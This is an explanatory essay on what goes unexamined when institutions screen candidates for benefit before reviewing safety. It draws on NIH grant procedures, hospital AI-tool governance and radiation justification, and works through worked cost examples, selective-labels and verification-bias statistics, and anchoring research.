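# What goes unexamined when benefit screening comes before safety review

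## What is benefit-first screening, and why do institutions use it?

In benefit-first screening, an institution first asks whether something is worth having, and examines its dangers only if the answer is yes. Research funders use it to decide which studies an ethics committee needs to look at. Hospitals use versions of it to choose software, and parts of drug development and AI development follow a similar order. It saves a lot of work, and for many decisions it does no harm. But it also means that people who are not considering safety decide which things never get a safety review.

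The benefit screen tests whether a candidate (a study, a product, an AI model) is valuable or promising enough to go further. In the safety review, people with the power to stop or change the candidate examine the harm it could do. Reviewers without that power are advisers. A gate is any point in a process where a candidate needs approval to continue. A screened-out candidate is one that the institution rejected at the benefit screen and therefore never reviewed for safety.

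An institution that wants to know about both benefit and harm can put the questions in four different orders.

| Order | Which candidates get a safety review | What the safety reviewers know about benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit first | Only those that passed the benefit screen | That colleagues have already judged the candidate worthwhile |
| Safety first | All of them | Nothing yet; the benefit screen comes later and covers only what the reviewers cleared |
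| Two separate reviews in parallel | All of them | Nothing, if the two groups keep apart |
| One joint weighing | All of them | Everything; the same people set benefit against harm in a single decision |

### One proposal, from intake to approval

In a hypothetical case, a vendor offers a hospital an AI triage tool that reads arriving emergency patients' notes and vital signs and suggests whom doctors should see first. The hospital's innovation committee has twelve AI proposals to consider that quarter, including this one. For each, it asks whether the problem is real, how much time or money the tool would save, and whether clinicians want it. The committee rejects eight and passes four. The triage tool passes because a simulation on last year's arrivals predicts shorter waits for the sickest patients.

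The IT staff then connect the tool to the patient records and run it in the background for six weeks, during which some nurses start glancing at its suggestions. The file reaches the safety committee only after managers have agreed a price with the vendor. The committee's members know roughly what to look for. Duke-Margolis (2026), the health policy institute at Duke University, lists performance drift (accuracy that slips over time) and bias among the added risks of clinical AI. For tools built on large language models, it adds hallucination (invented output) and overreliance by users. The committee checks the tool's accuracy in different patient groups, insists that nurses can override it, and approves it with conditions.

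Nobody in this story has been careless, and the review itself may have been excellent. Some things have still escaped it.

The safety committee never saw the eight rejected tools. This is mostly harmless, since a tool the hospital does not use cannot hurt its patients. But suppose one of the eight was a free chatbot for summarising referral letters, which the innovation committee rejected because the gain looked small. Several doctors might still use it on their own phones, without any safety review. Another might have been a simple scoring rule that saved fewer minutes than the AI tool but was far less risky, and the safety committee would have had no chance to compare the two. The hospital also cannot judge its own screen, because it never learns whether the tools it rejects are more or less dangerous than the ones it accepts.

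During the six weeks before the safety gate, staff copied patient data into a new system, and nurses may have changed a few decisions because of what they saw on a screen. Any harm from that had already happened when the committee met. The hospital may also have passed its point of commitment, the moment after which it is difficult or impossible for the deciding body to refuse a project.

The last omission occurs during the safety review itself, when the committee no longer considers alternatives to the tool. The hospital began with a problem, long waits, and several possible solutions, including more nurses. By the time the committee meets, it is deciding only whether this tool may go live and on what terms. The file its members read also opens with a predicted benefit, and experiments would be needed to tell whether that softens their doubts.

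### Arrangements that only look like it

Many review systems that leave things out are not benefit-first. One way to tell whether a system is benefit-first is to ask whether anyone would review the safety of a candidate that is both dangerous and worthless. In a benefit-first system nobody would, because the candidate would already have been rejected for having no benefit.

Unlike benefit-first screening, a company's policy of requiring stronger safeguards once an AI model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of measured ability, selects for something close to danger itself. A model that could do harm but had no commercial use would still get attention. Other rules apply when a product is sold or released. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) lists national requirements, including China's rules on generative AI, which demand a security assessment from companies that provide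 such products to the public. That kind of rule doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff, however valuable the model is.

A formal proposal can also trigger an assessment. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* explains that Stanford Health Care requires one for every proposed use of an AI tool. HEAL-AI is the Stanford laboratory that does the ethical part of the assessment. Stanford therefore assesses even useless proposals, but not a useful program that a doctor starts using without proposing it.

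These differences matter because they call for different remedies. A broader or fairer benefit screen would not help when a model escapes review because nobody is selling it. The categories can sometimes be hard to tell apart, however. Berrick, who studied company practice for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, found that companies start AI impact assessments because a law requires it, because they are developing a product or putting an existing technology to a new use, or because someone has spotted a legal, ethical or business risk. A favourable judgement of benefit is not one of these triggers, but people usually propose a product because they already believe it will be profitable, so an informal benefit screen has often taken place before the official process begins.

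### The argument from scarce reviewers

The clearest official case of benefit-first order is a rule at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States. Until 2000, scientists who applied for money to study human participants needed approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the local committee that approves research on people, by the time they applied or within 60 days after NIH received the application. The *Revised Policy for IRB Review of Human Subjects Protocols in Grant Applications* (2000) removed that deadline. NIH funded fewer than half of the applications it received, so the boards were reviewing many studies that would never get NIH money, and NIH wanted to reduce the work for both applicants and boards.

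Since then, scientific peer review has come first. The institution proceeds with the IRB review if the application's score falls in what NIH called the "fundable range", which extends some way past the expected funding cut-off. NIH calls this arrangement "just-in-time". Under its current *2.5.1 Just-in-Time Procedures*, applicants certify IRB approval after peer review, when NIH is considering the application for funding. They now also wait until then to certify approval by the committees that oversee animal research, which the 2000 policy had left at the earlier stage. At one time, according to NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, a percentile score of 20 or better on a standard research grant triggered an automatic request for the ethics paperwork.

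NIH did not make the order absolute. Peer reviewers were still to consider whether an application adequately protected its participants. Institutions could send a study to their IRB early, and NIH mentioned controversial research, HIV research and multicentre trials as cases where they might. Most important, NIH makes no award without IRB approval, so little NIH-funded work that could hurt a participant happens before that approval. A study whose application is rejected usually either does not take place or must find another funder and meet whatever rules that funder and the institution apply. These conditions favour putting benefit first, but they do not hold everywhere. US officials later used a similar sequence for research on dangerous pathogens, where missing a risk could do much more harm.

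One of the supports also weakened in February 2018, when NIH changed how it handled peer reviewers' concerns about human participants. Klugman wrote in *Insider Report* that such a concern had previously blocked a grant until NIH's central office had seen it resolved. After the change, that office stopped resolving these concerns, and NIH could make an award with the concern still open, as long as the terms restricted the research on people. NIH replied that its programme staff would still consider concerns from peer review and that IRB approval remained compulsory. Klugman, a bioethicist, thought the change was unlikely to let dangerous studies through, but he worried because a scientific reviewer sometimes has expertise that the local board lacks, and the central office had acted as a second reader.

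Hospitals choosing AI products face the same shortage of reviewers with a longer queue. Cairns, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*, report that by April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 1,200 devices that use AI, nearly 80% of them for radiology. They also cite a study of 100 AI products with the European CE mark, the sign that a product meets the legal requirements for sale. For 64 of them there was no peer-reviewed evidence, and only 18 had shown a tangible clinical effect. A hospital that gave all hundred a full safety evaluation would spend most of its effort on products it had little reason to want. (How much a screen saves depends on the price of each test and on how many candidates pass.)

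### The argument that no risk is justified without value

The ethical argument for screening by benefit first would hold even if reviewers were plentiful. Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, set out seven requirements for research on people, the first of which is value. A study has value if it could lead to better health or to important knowledge. It has none if its hypothesis is trifling, if it repeats a proven result, or if nobody is likely to publish its findings. Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons for the requirement: money for research is limited, and researchers should not expose people to possible harm without some possible benefit to science or society. Grady illustrates the idea, in Relias Media's *NIH's 7 principles relating to clinical research ethics*, with a colleague's nightmare in which someone describes successfully transplanting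 an appendix into a research participant, an operation nobody needed.

If only a study's benefits can justify its risks, a safety review of a worthless study is wasted effort, because any risk would be too much.

The argument soundly establishes that value is necessary, but not when to check for it. Emanuel and colleagues treat a favourable balance of risk and benefit as equally necessary, so a study that fails on risk is as unacceptable as one that fails on value. Their list follows a study from conception to implementation. This sequence makes sense for planning research, but it is a weaker reason for fixing the order of review.

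Their account also includes a small example of reviewers treating an early verdict as settled. When reviewers weigh risks against benefits, they concentrate on benefits to the individual participants. The benefits to society "are assumed if the research is deemed to be of value and valid". This shortcut is reasonable for a late-stage drug trial, in which patients may well gain from taking part. It fails for an early toxicity study that offers participants nothing, so the three authors ask for an additional judgement about whether the knowledge justifies the risk to these people. That judgement depends on how much value the study has, which a benefit screen doesn't show if it records only pass or fail.

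Radiation protection starts from the same intuition but uses a different procedure. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie national radiation rules, begins with the principle of justification, under which any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. This is a joint weighing rather than a benefit screen, because the decision must explicitly include the expected harm from radiation, along with other risks and costs. The ICRP asks authorities to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable only for activities that have passed this test. Authorities therefore consider harm when deciding whether an activity should proceed and again, in more detail, when deciding how.

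Weighing benefit and harm together also leaves gaps. The ICRP requires only that the net benefit be positive, and it regards the search for the best available alternative as beyond the responsibility of radiation protection authorities. A practice can therefore be justified even if no one has examined a safer way to achieve the same end. The principle is also imprecise, and in 2023 an ICRP task group was still trying to clarify what "more good than harm" means in society today and on what basis anyone should judge it.

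A recent British decision illustrates both the strength of the procedure and a possible weakness. The UK government ruled, in *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification* (2026), that the benefits of a small nuclear reactor designed by Rolls-Royce outweigh the detriments. The ruling covers carbon savings and economic gains alongside radiation doses, accidents, waste and effects on wildlife. It is an early, general judgement about a type of reactor and does not license anyone to build one, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification* points out. Detailed safety regulation comes afterwards. Officials had consulted the public on whether the application was fit to assess and had expected to consult again on the proposed decision, but they dropped the second round. The law did not require it, and the nuclear, health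 and environmental regulators were statutory consultees throughout. Even so, the stated reason for dropping a consultation that might have raised objections was that the evidence showed "a clear balance of benefits over detriments".

### The argument that risk depends on use

The third argument is that nobody can say how dangerous the triage tool is without knowing how the hospital will use it. A wrong answer may waste a few seconds if the tool only shows a suggestion to an experienced nurse, but it could leave a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room if the tool orders the queue by itself. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care assesses proposed AI tools. Its FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessment begins by defining the problem, the need and the intended use, because the rest depends on them.

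General-purpose models make the difficulty worse. Companies told Berrick that they struggle to foresee these models' risks because the models have so many possible uses. A common risk formula multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity, but the likelihood depends on users and settings that the company may not be able to predict.

This is a good reason to describe the use first, but not yet a reason to approve it first, and discussions of the subject easily confuse the two. The Stanford procedure separates them. Once the staff have defined the use, three studies can go ahead in any order: a simulation of how useful the tool would be, a financial projection, and an ethical analysis that includes possible harm to patients. The ethicists need to know what the tool is for, but not whether it is worth buying. A benefit screen built around the intended use also directs attention to that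 use, although much of the danger may come from uses that nobody proposed. Most of the companies in Berrick's study did try to consider unintended uses as well.

### How organisations order the questions for AI projects

Stanford's team recommends the second and third stages according to the potential impact and value shown in the first. These later stages cover testing the model on local data, technical requirements and the monitoring plan, where many safety problems would come to light. Of the first six tools that Callahan and colleagues report on, two went on to planning and implementation. The ethical analysis runs alongside the estimate of benefit, but much of the technical examination happens only after a favourable result. More recently, Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, said that the vetting of value through governance happens "before we get started"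 (Healthcare Innovation, *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models*, 2026).

The radiology department at Leeds, a large English teaching hospital, comes nearer to a benefit-first order. Its AI board held a half-day workshop to identify priority uses, then reviewed the products on the market that served them. The board also gives products a combined score to help decide which deserve more detailed evaluation. Cairns and colleagues include legal compliance and the risk of bias in the score, so the board considers safety early. But the closer testing is for products it has already selected. This testing takes place on a separate server where a tool cannot affect patients, which removes much of the danger from the period before approval. In the invented hospital, that danger remained because nurses glanced at a live screen.

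*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* recommends the reverse order, in which a hospital first places a proposal in one of three risk categories and then weighs the risks against the expected benefits.

Berrick's study is the broadest evidence on companies in general. The Future of Privacy Forum consulted more than 60 of them during 2024 through a workshop, other meetings and individual interviews. Berrick found four common steps, though companies do not all take them in the same order: starting an assessment, gathering information about the model and system, assessing risks and benefits, and choosing and testing ways to manage the risks. The typical process therefore formally weighs risks and benefits together, in a single step. Some companies use a grid that plots levels of risk against levels of benefit, and higher-risk uses generally get more scrutiny. The companies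 spoke anonymously, and many were members of the forum, which probably biases the sample towards firms that take the subject seriously. Berrick also reports tendencies without counting how many companies share each one.

The same study contains signs that a favourable view of a project can influence the assessment from outside. Companies may look less closely at AI systems from well-known suppliers or suppliers they already work with. Risk managers who conclude that a use of AI is very risky may meet resistance because the business is under pressure to build or adopt AI. Leaders may then ask them to focus on managing the risk instead. Such a company's written procedure weighs benefits and risks together, but its practice is closer to benefit-first screening, since reviewers can still change a project but can no longer expect to stop it.

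## When does the order of two tests change the outcome?

Suppose an institution approves a candidate only if it passes both a benefit screen and a safety review. If each candidate would get the same two results whichever test came first, the order doesn't affect which candidates the institution approves. It changes only how many tests the institution has to run.

A database search for records that meet several conditions can check the conditions in any order, and software engineers use this to speed up searches. According to *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026), the order "changes only the cost, never the row's truth value". The paper deals with searches in which an AI model judges each record, so each check the software skips saves money.

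### One thousand candidates

In an invented example, an institution has 1,000 candidates. One in five would pass the benefit screen, and one in ten is hazardous, with hazards equally common among useful and useless candidates. A benefit screen takes 1 unit of resources and a safety review takes 20. For now, the review catches every hazard and raises no false alarms.

| Order | Cost of the first test | Cost of the second test | Total cost | Approved |
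|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit first | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 200 × 20 = 4,000 | 5,000 | 180 |
| Safety first | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | 900 × 1 = 900 | 20,900 | 180 |

Screening for benefit first costs about three-quarters less than reviewing safety first and approves the same 180 candidates. The 800 candidates that the institution rejected include 80 hazardous ones that nobody reviewed for safety, but these do no damage as long as nobody uses them.

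The two orders also give the same outcome when the safety review makes mistakes. If it catches 90% of hazards and the benefit screen comes first, 20 hazardous candidates reach the reviewers, who miss 2. If the safety review comes first, the reviewers miss 10 of 100, and the benefit screen then removes 8 of those, which also leaves 2. Böttcher and Felder (2025) prove the equivalent result for medicine in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*. When doctors treat only patients who test positive on both of two imperfect tests, swapping the tests changes the expected cost and harm of testing but not the value of the information.

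The institution will approve the same candidates in either order as long as carrying out one test does not alter the result of the other. People often say that this holds for "independent" tests, but the results do not have to be statistically independent. Useful candidates might be hazardous more often than useless ones, for example, and the order of the tests would still not change which candidates are approved.

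### Which test is cheaper to run first

The cheaper order follows from a short calculation. Test A costs *a* per candidate and passes a share *p* of them, while test B costs *b* and passes a share *q*. Running A first costs *a* + *pb* per candidate on average, because only the share that passes A goes on to B. Running B first costs *b* + *qa*. A should therefore go first when

*a* + *pb* < *b* + *qa*, which rearranges to *a* / (1 − *p*) < *b* / (1 − *q*).

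Since 1 − *p* is the probability that test A rejects a candidate, the rule is to start with the test that has the lower ratio of cost to probability of rejection. This ratio is the test's average cost per rejection. In the example, it is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 units for the benefit screen and 20 / 0.1 = 200 units for the safety review.

*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) traces the ratio rule to a 1972 paper by Butterworth on finding faults in machinery. *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) gives a short proof for any number of tests. If two neighbouring tests are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers the expected cost, and repeated swaps lead to the lowest-cost sequence. In the paper's simulations of 500 sets of 50 tests, two common rules of thumb, running the lowest-cost test first and running the most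 selective test first, never beat the ratio rule.

Reviewing safety first costs less when the benefit test is expensive enough. If an institution could measure benefit only with a large trial that cost 500 units per candidate, the benefit screen's ratio would be 625, compared with 200 for the safety review. Testing safety first would cost 470,000 units, and testing benefit first would cost 504,000. With the other figures unchanged, safety first becomes the less expensive order once a benefit test costs more than 160 units, which is eight times the cost of a safety review.

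The choice of order is less clear when a safety check is very cheap. Suppose the institution in the first example adds a one-page hazard checklist that costs 0.1 units per candidate and rejects 5% of candidates, leaving the full review for later. The checklist's ratio is 2, so the rule puts it after the benefit screen. The two stages together cost 1,020 units in that order and 1,050 if the checklist comes first. For the extra 30 units, the institution would have some safety information on all 1,000 candidates.

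Statistical independence matters once there are three or more tests. Ünlüyurt reports that if the results are related, finding the cheapest order is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of tests grows. A fast method can, however, find an order that costs at most four times the minimum. Two tests have only two possible orders, so an institution can calculate the cost of each.

### Picking the best is not a fixed test

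Everything so far assumes a fixed pass mark, so each candidate passes or fails on its own merits. Many benefit screens instead compare candidates with one another. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023), a theory of how people narrow down their options, calls two filters commutative if they leave the same options in either order. This often depends on whether an option's result on each filter is independent of the other options on the list.

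Suppose the institution has 200 places and gives them to the most useful candidates. If it screens for benefit first, it picks the best 200, the safety review removes 20, and 20 places stay empty. If it reviews safety first, it picks the best 200 of the 900 safe candidates and fills every place. The extra 20 are safe candidates who ranked just below the cutoff in the benefit screening. An institution can select them without changing the order if it keeps a reserve list, as the NIH in effect does with its "fundable range".

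The order matters most when only one option can be chosen. A hospital that first picks the most useful way to reduce long waits may choose the AI triage tool, find that it fails the safety review, and have nothing left to approve. If it had reviewed all the options for safety first, it would have chosen the simple scoring rule. *Preference Queries*, a paper on database searches that return only the best records, gives the exact condition under which the order makes no difference. For safety review, the condition is that every option ranked above a safe one is also safe, which few institutions could guarantee.

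Even if the pass mark is fixed, the order can change the outcome under four conditions: the first verdict influences the safety reviewers, candidates do harm before or without approval, a commitment makes refusal harder, or evidence about the rejected candidates is lost.

### A verdict that sways the reviewers

Suppose safety reviewers become less suspicious when they know colleagues have judged a candidate worthwhile, and their detection rate falls from 90% to 70%. The 70% is only an illustration, and experiments are needed to find out whether this effect exists and how large it is. If benefit screening comes first, 6 of the 20 hazardous candidates that reach the safety reviewers would then pass instead of 2. If safety review comes first, the reviewers have no benefit verdict to consider, so only 2 hazardous candidates would pass both tests.

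Avoiding those four extra hazards by putting safety review first costs about 15,900 units more, or roughly 4,000 units per hazard, which is the cost of 200 safety reviews. That is perhaps worthwhile for software that could leave a heart attack untreated, but not for software that occasionally double-books a meeting room. Hiding the benefit verdict from the safety reviewers would cost much less, but in a strict benefit-first system they can guess the verdict because they only receive software that passed the benefit screening.

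Reviewing safety first might cause a similar problem if a clean safety report made the benefit judges more generous. The candidates they wrongly approved would mostly be harmless but of little use.

A low detection rate does not by itself prove that the benefit verdict swayed reviewers. Hazards in useful candidates may be harder to find, perhaps because those candidates are more complicated. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the hazards in useful candidates and 95% of those in useless ones, whatever they have been told about benefit. If they review all 1,000 candidates, they catch 14 of 20 hazards in the useful ones and 76 of 80 in the useless ones, for an overall rate of 90%. If they review only candidates that passed the benefit screen, their rate is 70%. Six hazardous candidates are approved in either order, though an observer might blame the early verdict for the lower rate.

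According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when the results of two tests are related, the second test's detection rate differs between people who tested positive on the first and those who tested negative. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, warn that a test's measured accuracy when it comes second in a series may differ from its accuracy when doctors use it on everyone. To isolate the influence of an earlier verdict, an experimenter has to give reviewers the same candidates with and without it.

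### Harm before approval, or without it

The cost-ratio rule includes what the institution spends on testing but not the effects candidates have before testing ends. Böttcher and Felder partly address this by including any harm the test does to the patient, such as the risk of an invasive procedure, in the test's cost. A benefit screen that involves real use can also do harm. The hospital's triage tool was already influencing some nurses during the six weeks before its safety review.

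In the thousand-candidate example, suppose the benefit screen is a short live trial in which each hazardous candidate does harm worth *H* units. Screening for benefit first exposes people to all 100 hazardous candidates, so its total cost is 5,000 + 100*H*. Reviewing safety first, with a perfect review, exposes people to none of them and still costs 20,900. The two totals are equal when *H* is 159, about eight times the cost of one safety review. If *H* is higher, reviewing safety first costs less, even though both orders approve the same 180 candidates.

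The ratio rule does not give this answer because it assumes that each test has a fixed cost, whereas the trial becomes less harmful once reviewers have removed the hazardous candidates. Ünlüyurt describes models in which a test's cost depends on the test before it, for instance because an inspector has to travel between sites. With only two tests, comparing the totals for the two orders is enough.

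Some candidates do harm without being approved, as the rejected chatbot on the doctors' phones might. If people go on to use 5% of the 800 rejected candidates, 40 will be in use, and on average 4 of those will be hazardous. A safety review that catches 90% of hazards approves only 2 hazardous candidates, so unapproved use would do twice as much damage as the reviewers' mistakes. The institution would also be unlikely to notice, since nobody has examined those 40 for safety.

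Reviewing safety first would have identified most of the four. Staff who ignore a rejection for lack of benefit might ignore a safety warning too, but "we found that it invents drug doses" at least gives them a better reason to stop than "we didn't think it would save much time".

### Commitments that make refusal expensive

The order can also change the outcome even when reviewers find every hazard and managers reason correctly. Suppose a hospital expects a tool to bring benefits worth 100 units, and its safety committee expects the tool to do harm worth 130. If the hospital has signed nothing, refusing loses nothing and approving loses 30, so managers refuse. If it has already signed a contract with a cancellation fee of 50, refusing loses 50 and approving still loses 30, so managers approve.

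This calculation includes the fee for getting out, the cost of going back to the old system, and the trouble of replacing staff who left because the tool was coming. It excludes money the hospital has already spent, because that money is gone either way. Managers who also feel bound by past spending will accept even worse tools. If 5 of the 20 hazardous candidates in the thousand-candidate example are bad enough to refuse before a commitment but not after it, the institution approves those five even though its reviewers identified every hazardous candidate.

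Screening for benefit first creates a risk because a favourable verdict gives people a reason to start negotiating, hiring and building before the safety review. An institution can keep this order and remove the risk if it commits to nothing until the review is over, as the NIH largely does. Reviewing safety first would not help a hospital that had signed a contract before either test.

### What an institution cannot learn about the candidates it rejects

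In the first example, hazards were equally common among high-benefit and low-benefit candidates. Suppose instead that 25% of high-benefit candidates and 5% of low-benefit candidates are hazardous.

| Group | Candidates | Hazardous | Reviewed for safety under benefit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | 200 | 50 | Yes |
| Low benefit | 800 | 40 | No |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 200 candidates, 50 of them hazardous |

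The reviewers see a hazard rate of 25%, but the rate among all candidates is 9%. Forty of the 90 hazards never reach them. With a perfect review, the institution approves the same 150 candidates in either order, but the order can still affect later decisions that rely on the 25% figure. For example, if the institution considered lowering the benefit bar to admit another 100 candidates, it would expect 25 hazards among them, instead of the roughly 5 expected at the low-benefit rate, and might drop the idea.

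No one can detect the error from the review records alone. The records list 50 hazards among 200 candidates and omit the other 800, so the true hazard rate could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the 800 is hazardous, to 85%, if all of them are.

The example also supports benefit screening. When usefulness and danger rise together, the screen sends the more dangerous candidates to review. A random 200 candidates would contain 18 hazards on average, while the 200 most useful contain 50. Usefulness and danger often have a common source. A program that is good at finding security flaws, for example, is valuable to defenders and attackers for the same reason. In such cases, an institution gets a rough danger filter without running a separate test, though in the example it misses 44% of the hazards.

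If the relationship is reversed, so that 5% of high-benefit and 25% of low-benefit candidates are hazardous, the reviewers see only 10 of the 210 hazardous candidates. They report a reassuring rate of 5% when the true rate is 21%. The institution is then most complacent when its rejected candidates are most dangerous, and that complacency could do serious harm if anyone uses those candidates without permission.

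Courts and banks also can't observe how the people they detain or turn down would have behaved. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime, the outcomes that bail risk scores try to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this as its main example of what researchers call selective labels, outcomes that exist only for the people whom an earlier decision let through.

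A lender can measure how much its screening distorts its estimates if it is willing to lose some money by approving applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a company that did this, which included the repayment records of applicants it would normally have refused. The paper measures how well a scoring model separated defaulters from people who repaid, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Estimates that used only normally accepted applicants typically missed the model's true score by about 0.12. A method that filled in probable outcomes for the rejected applicants cut the typical error to about 0.01. The usual estimates were too optimistic, so a lender that relied on them could expect more defaults than it had planned for.

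The error can go in either direction. In simulations of clinical prediction models, *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found that performance estimates were too high when the observed cases were easy and too low when they were hard. To correct its figures, an institution therefore has to know something about how the cases were selected, and can't just subtract a standard amount.

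Selection can even reverse a warning sign, so that higher risk scores go with fewer bad outcomes. Doctors can settle some heart diagnoses only by catheterisation, which means threading a thin tube to the heart, and they do this only for patients who worry them. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models on catheterised patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 among catheterised patients. Among patients whom doctors had not sent for testing, they scored between 0.38 and 0.48 at predicting deaths and other serious heart events over the next 30 days, which is worse than guessing.

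Part of that drop may come from the change of outcome, since untested patients have no confirmed diagnosis to predict. But Schubert and colleagues also explain how selection could produce a reversal. A doctor orders catheterisation for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is alarming, such as severe chest pain. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with disease unusually often, and a model trained on their ECGs alone will pick up that association, which doesn't hold for other patients. A benefit-first institution would run a similar risk if it built a hazard checklist from its past reviews and then applied it to the kinds of candidate it usually rejects.

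### How partial verification flatters a test

The same missing evidence makes it hard for an institution to judge its own screen. In medicine, this problem is called partial verification. It occurs when doctors check for a disease mainly in people with a particular result on an earlier test, then use those people to judge how accurate that test is.

Suppose 100 people have a disease and a test catches 80 of them. Doctors do a biopsy on everyone who tests positive but on only a tenth of those who test negative. They find the 80 cases that the test caught and, on average, 2 of the 20 that it missed. The test seems to have caught 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, when the true figure is 80%. If doctors did no biopsies on people who tested negative, the test would seem to catch 100% of cases, however many it missed.

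A benefit screen looks better than it is because an institution usually finds out how its accepted candidates performed, but hears about a rejected one only if somebody else adopts it and succeeds. The institution therefore rarely learns which valuable candidates it wrongly rejected, and it sees little evidence for the belief that the screen also removes dangerous ones.

The statisticians Begg and Greenes published a correction method in 1983. It assumes that the people with negative results who were checked are typical of those who were not, and scales up the checked group's results to cover both. In the example, doctors found 2 missed cases, and each represents 10, so the method estimates 20 missed cases and recovers the true figure of 80%.

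Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and biopsies on 75 of those find 50 cancers. The other 400 have normal results, and biopsies on 40 of them find 5 cancers. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying the biopsy results to everyone scanned gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones, so the scan detected only about 57% of cancers. The share of healthy people it correctly cleared rises from 58% to 91%.

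The correction depends on a handful of cases, so a small change in their number can change the result substantially. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected detection rate would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with 1 cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also found a published study of a cervical cancer test with a corrected detection rate of 100%, and calculated that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Effective screening programmes miss few cases, so this problem affects them too.

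*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if the decision to check someone depended only on the test result, the share of people with that result who have the disease is still correct. In the second thousand-candidate example, 25% is therefore the correct hazard rate among high-benefit candidates. The institution makes a mistake only when it applies that rate to candidates it has not reviewed.

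*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking a random share of people with negative results. Reviewing a few rejected candidates at random would serve the same purpose in a benefit-first system. The paper's own data show how little evidence there can be without such checks. In a British study that used three prostate cancer tests, correcting for partial verification hardly changed the estimated detection rates, but this is weak reassurance because only one of the 221 men with three negative results had a biopsy. He had it because software had flagged something on his scan, so he was hardly typical of the group.

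## Does a favourable first verdict change how risks are judged?

In the example with 1,000 candidates, a favourable benefit verdict was assumed to cut safety reviewers' detection rate from 90% to 70%, but no experiment seems to have measured the real effect. Psychologists have shown in large samples of laypeople that reading about a technology's benefits lowers its perceived risk by roughly half a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on experts is more mixed, since they sometimes follow an earlier opinion and sometimes lean against it. People who take over a decision also tend to defend it less than the person who made it.

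### The pull of an earlier number

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier figure or verdict on a later judgement. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration. People watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

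Another of their experiments varied only the order of the information. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320, because the students had time for only the first few steps and did not adjust far enough from there.

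Anchoring has held up much better than many findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, most of them students or online volunteers. They tested anchoring with four questions, each with a figure that was obviously too low or too high. People told that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guessed 11,800 feet on average, while those told that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that anchoring was one of five effects that were stronger than in the original experiments.

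The largest review, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 measured effects and found that high and low anchors moved answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations. This means a typical person in the high-anchor group gives a higher answer than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The effect stayed large after correcting for journals' preference for positive results, but it was weak or absent when the anchor was a random number or measured something other than the quantity in question. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also includes an experiment with 1,968 people and reports that knowledge of the subject reduces anchoring too.

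The condition about different quantities matters most for benefit screening. "Saves 40 minutes a shift" does not measure harm, so anchoring in the strict sense gives little reason to expect it to lower a safety committee's estimate of harm. A vendor's claim that its triage tool misses 2% of heart attacks does measure harm. It also isn't random, and the committee would be foolish to ignore it completely. But a figure like that can appear at the start of the file whichever review comes first.

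### Judging risk from an overall impression

A favourable benefit verdict could still change how people judge risk by changing how they feel about the thing being judged. People who use the affect heuristic judge both risk and benefit from one overall feeling, so what seems good also seems safe. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that in the real world risk and benefit tend to rise together, because society does not usually tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet in surveys people give low risk ratings to things they consider beneficial, such as vaccines and X-rays, and high risk ratings to things they consider useless.

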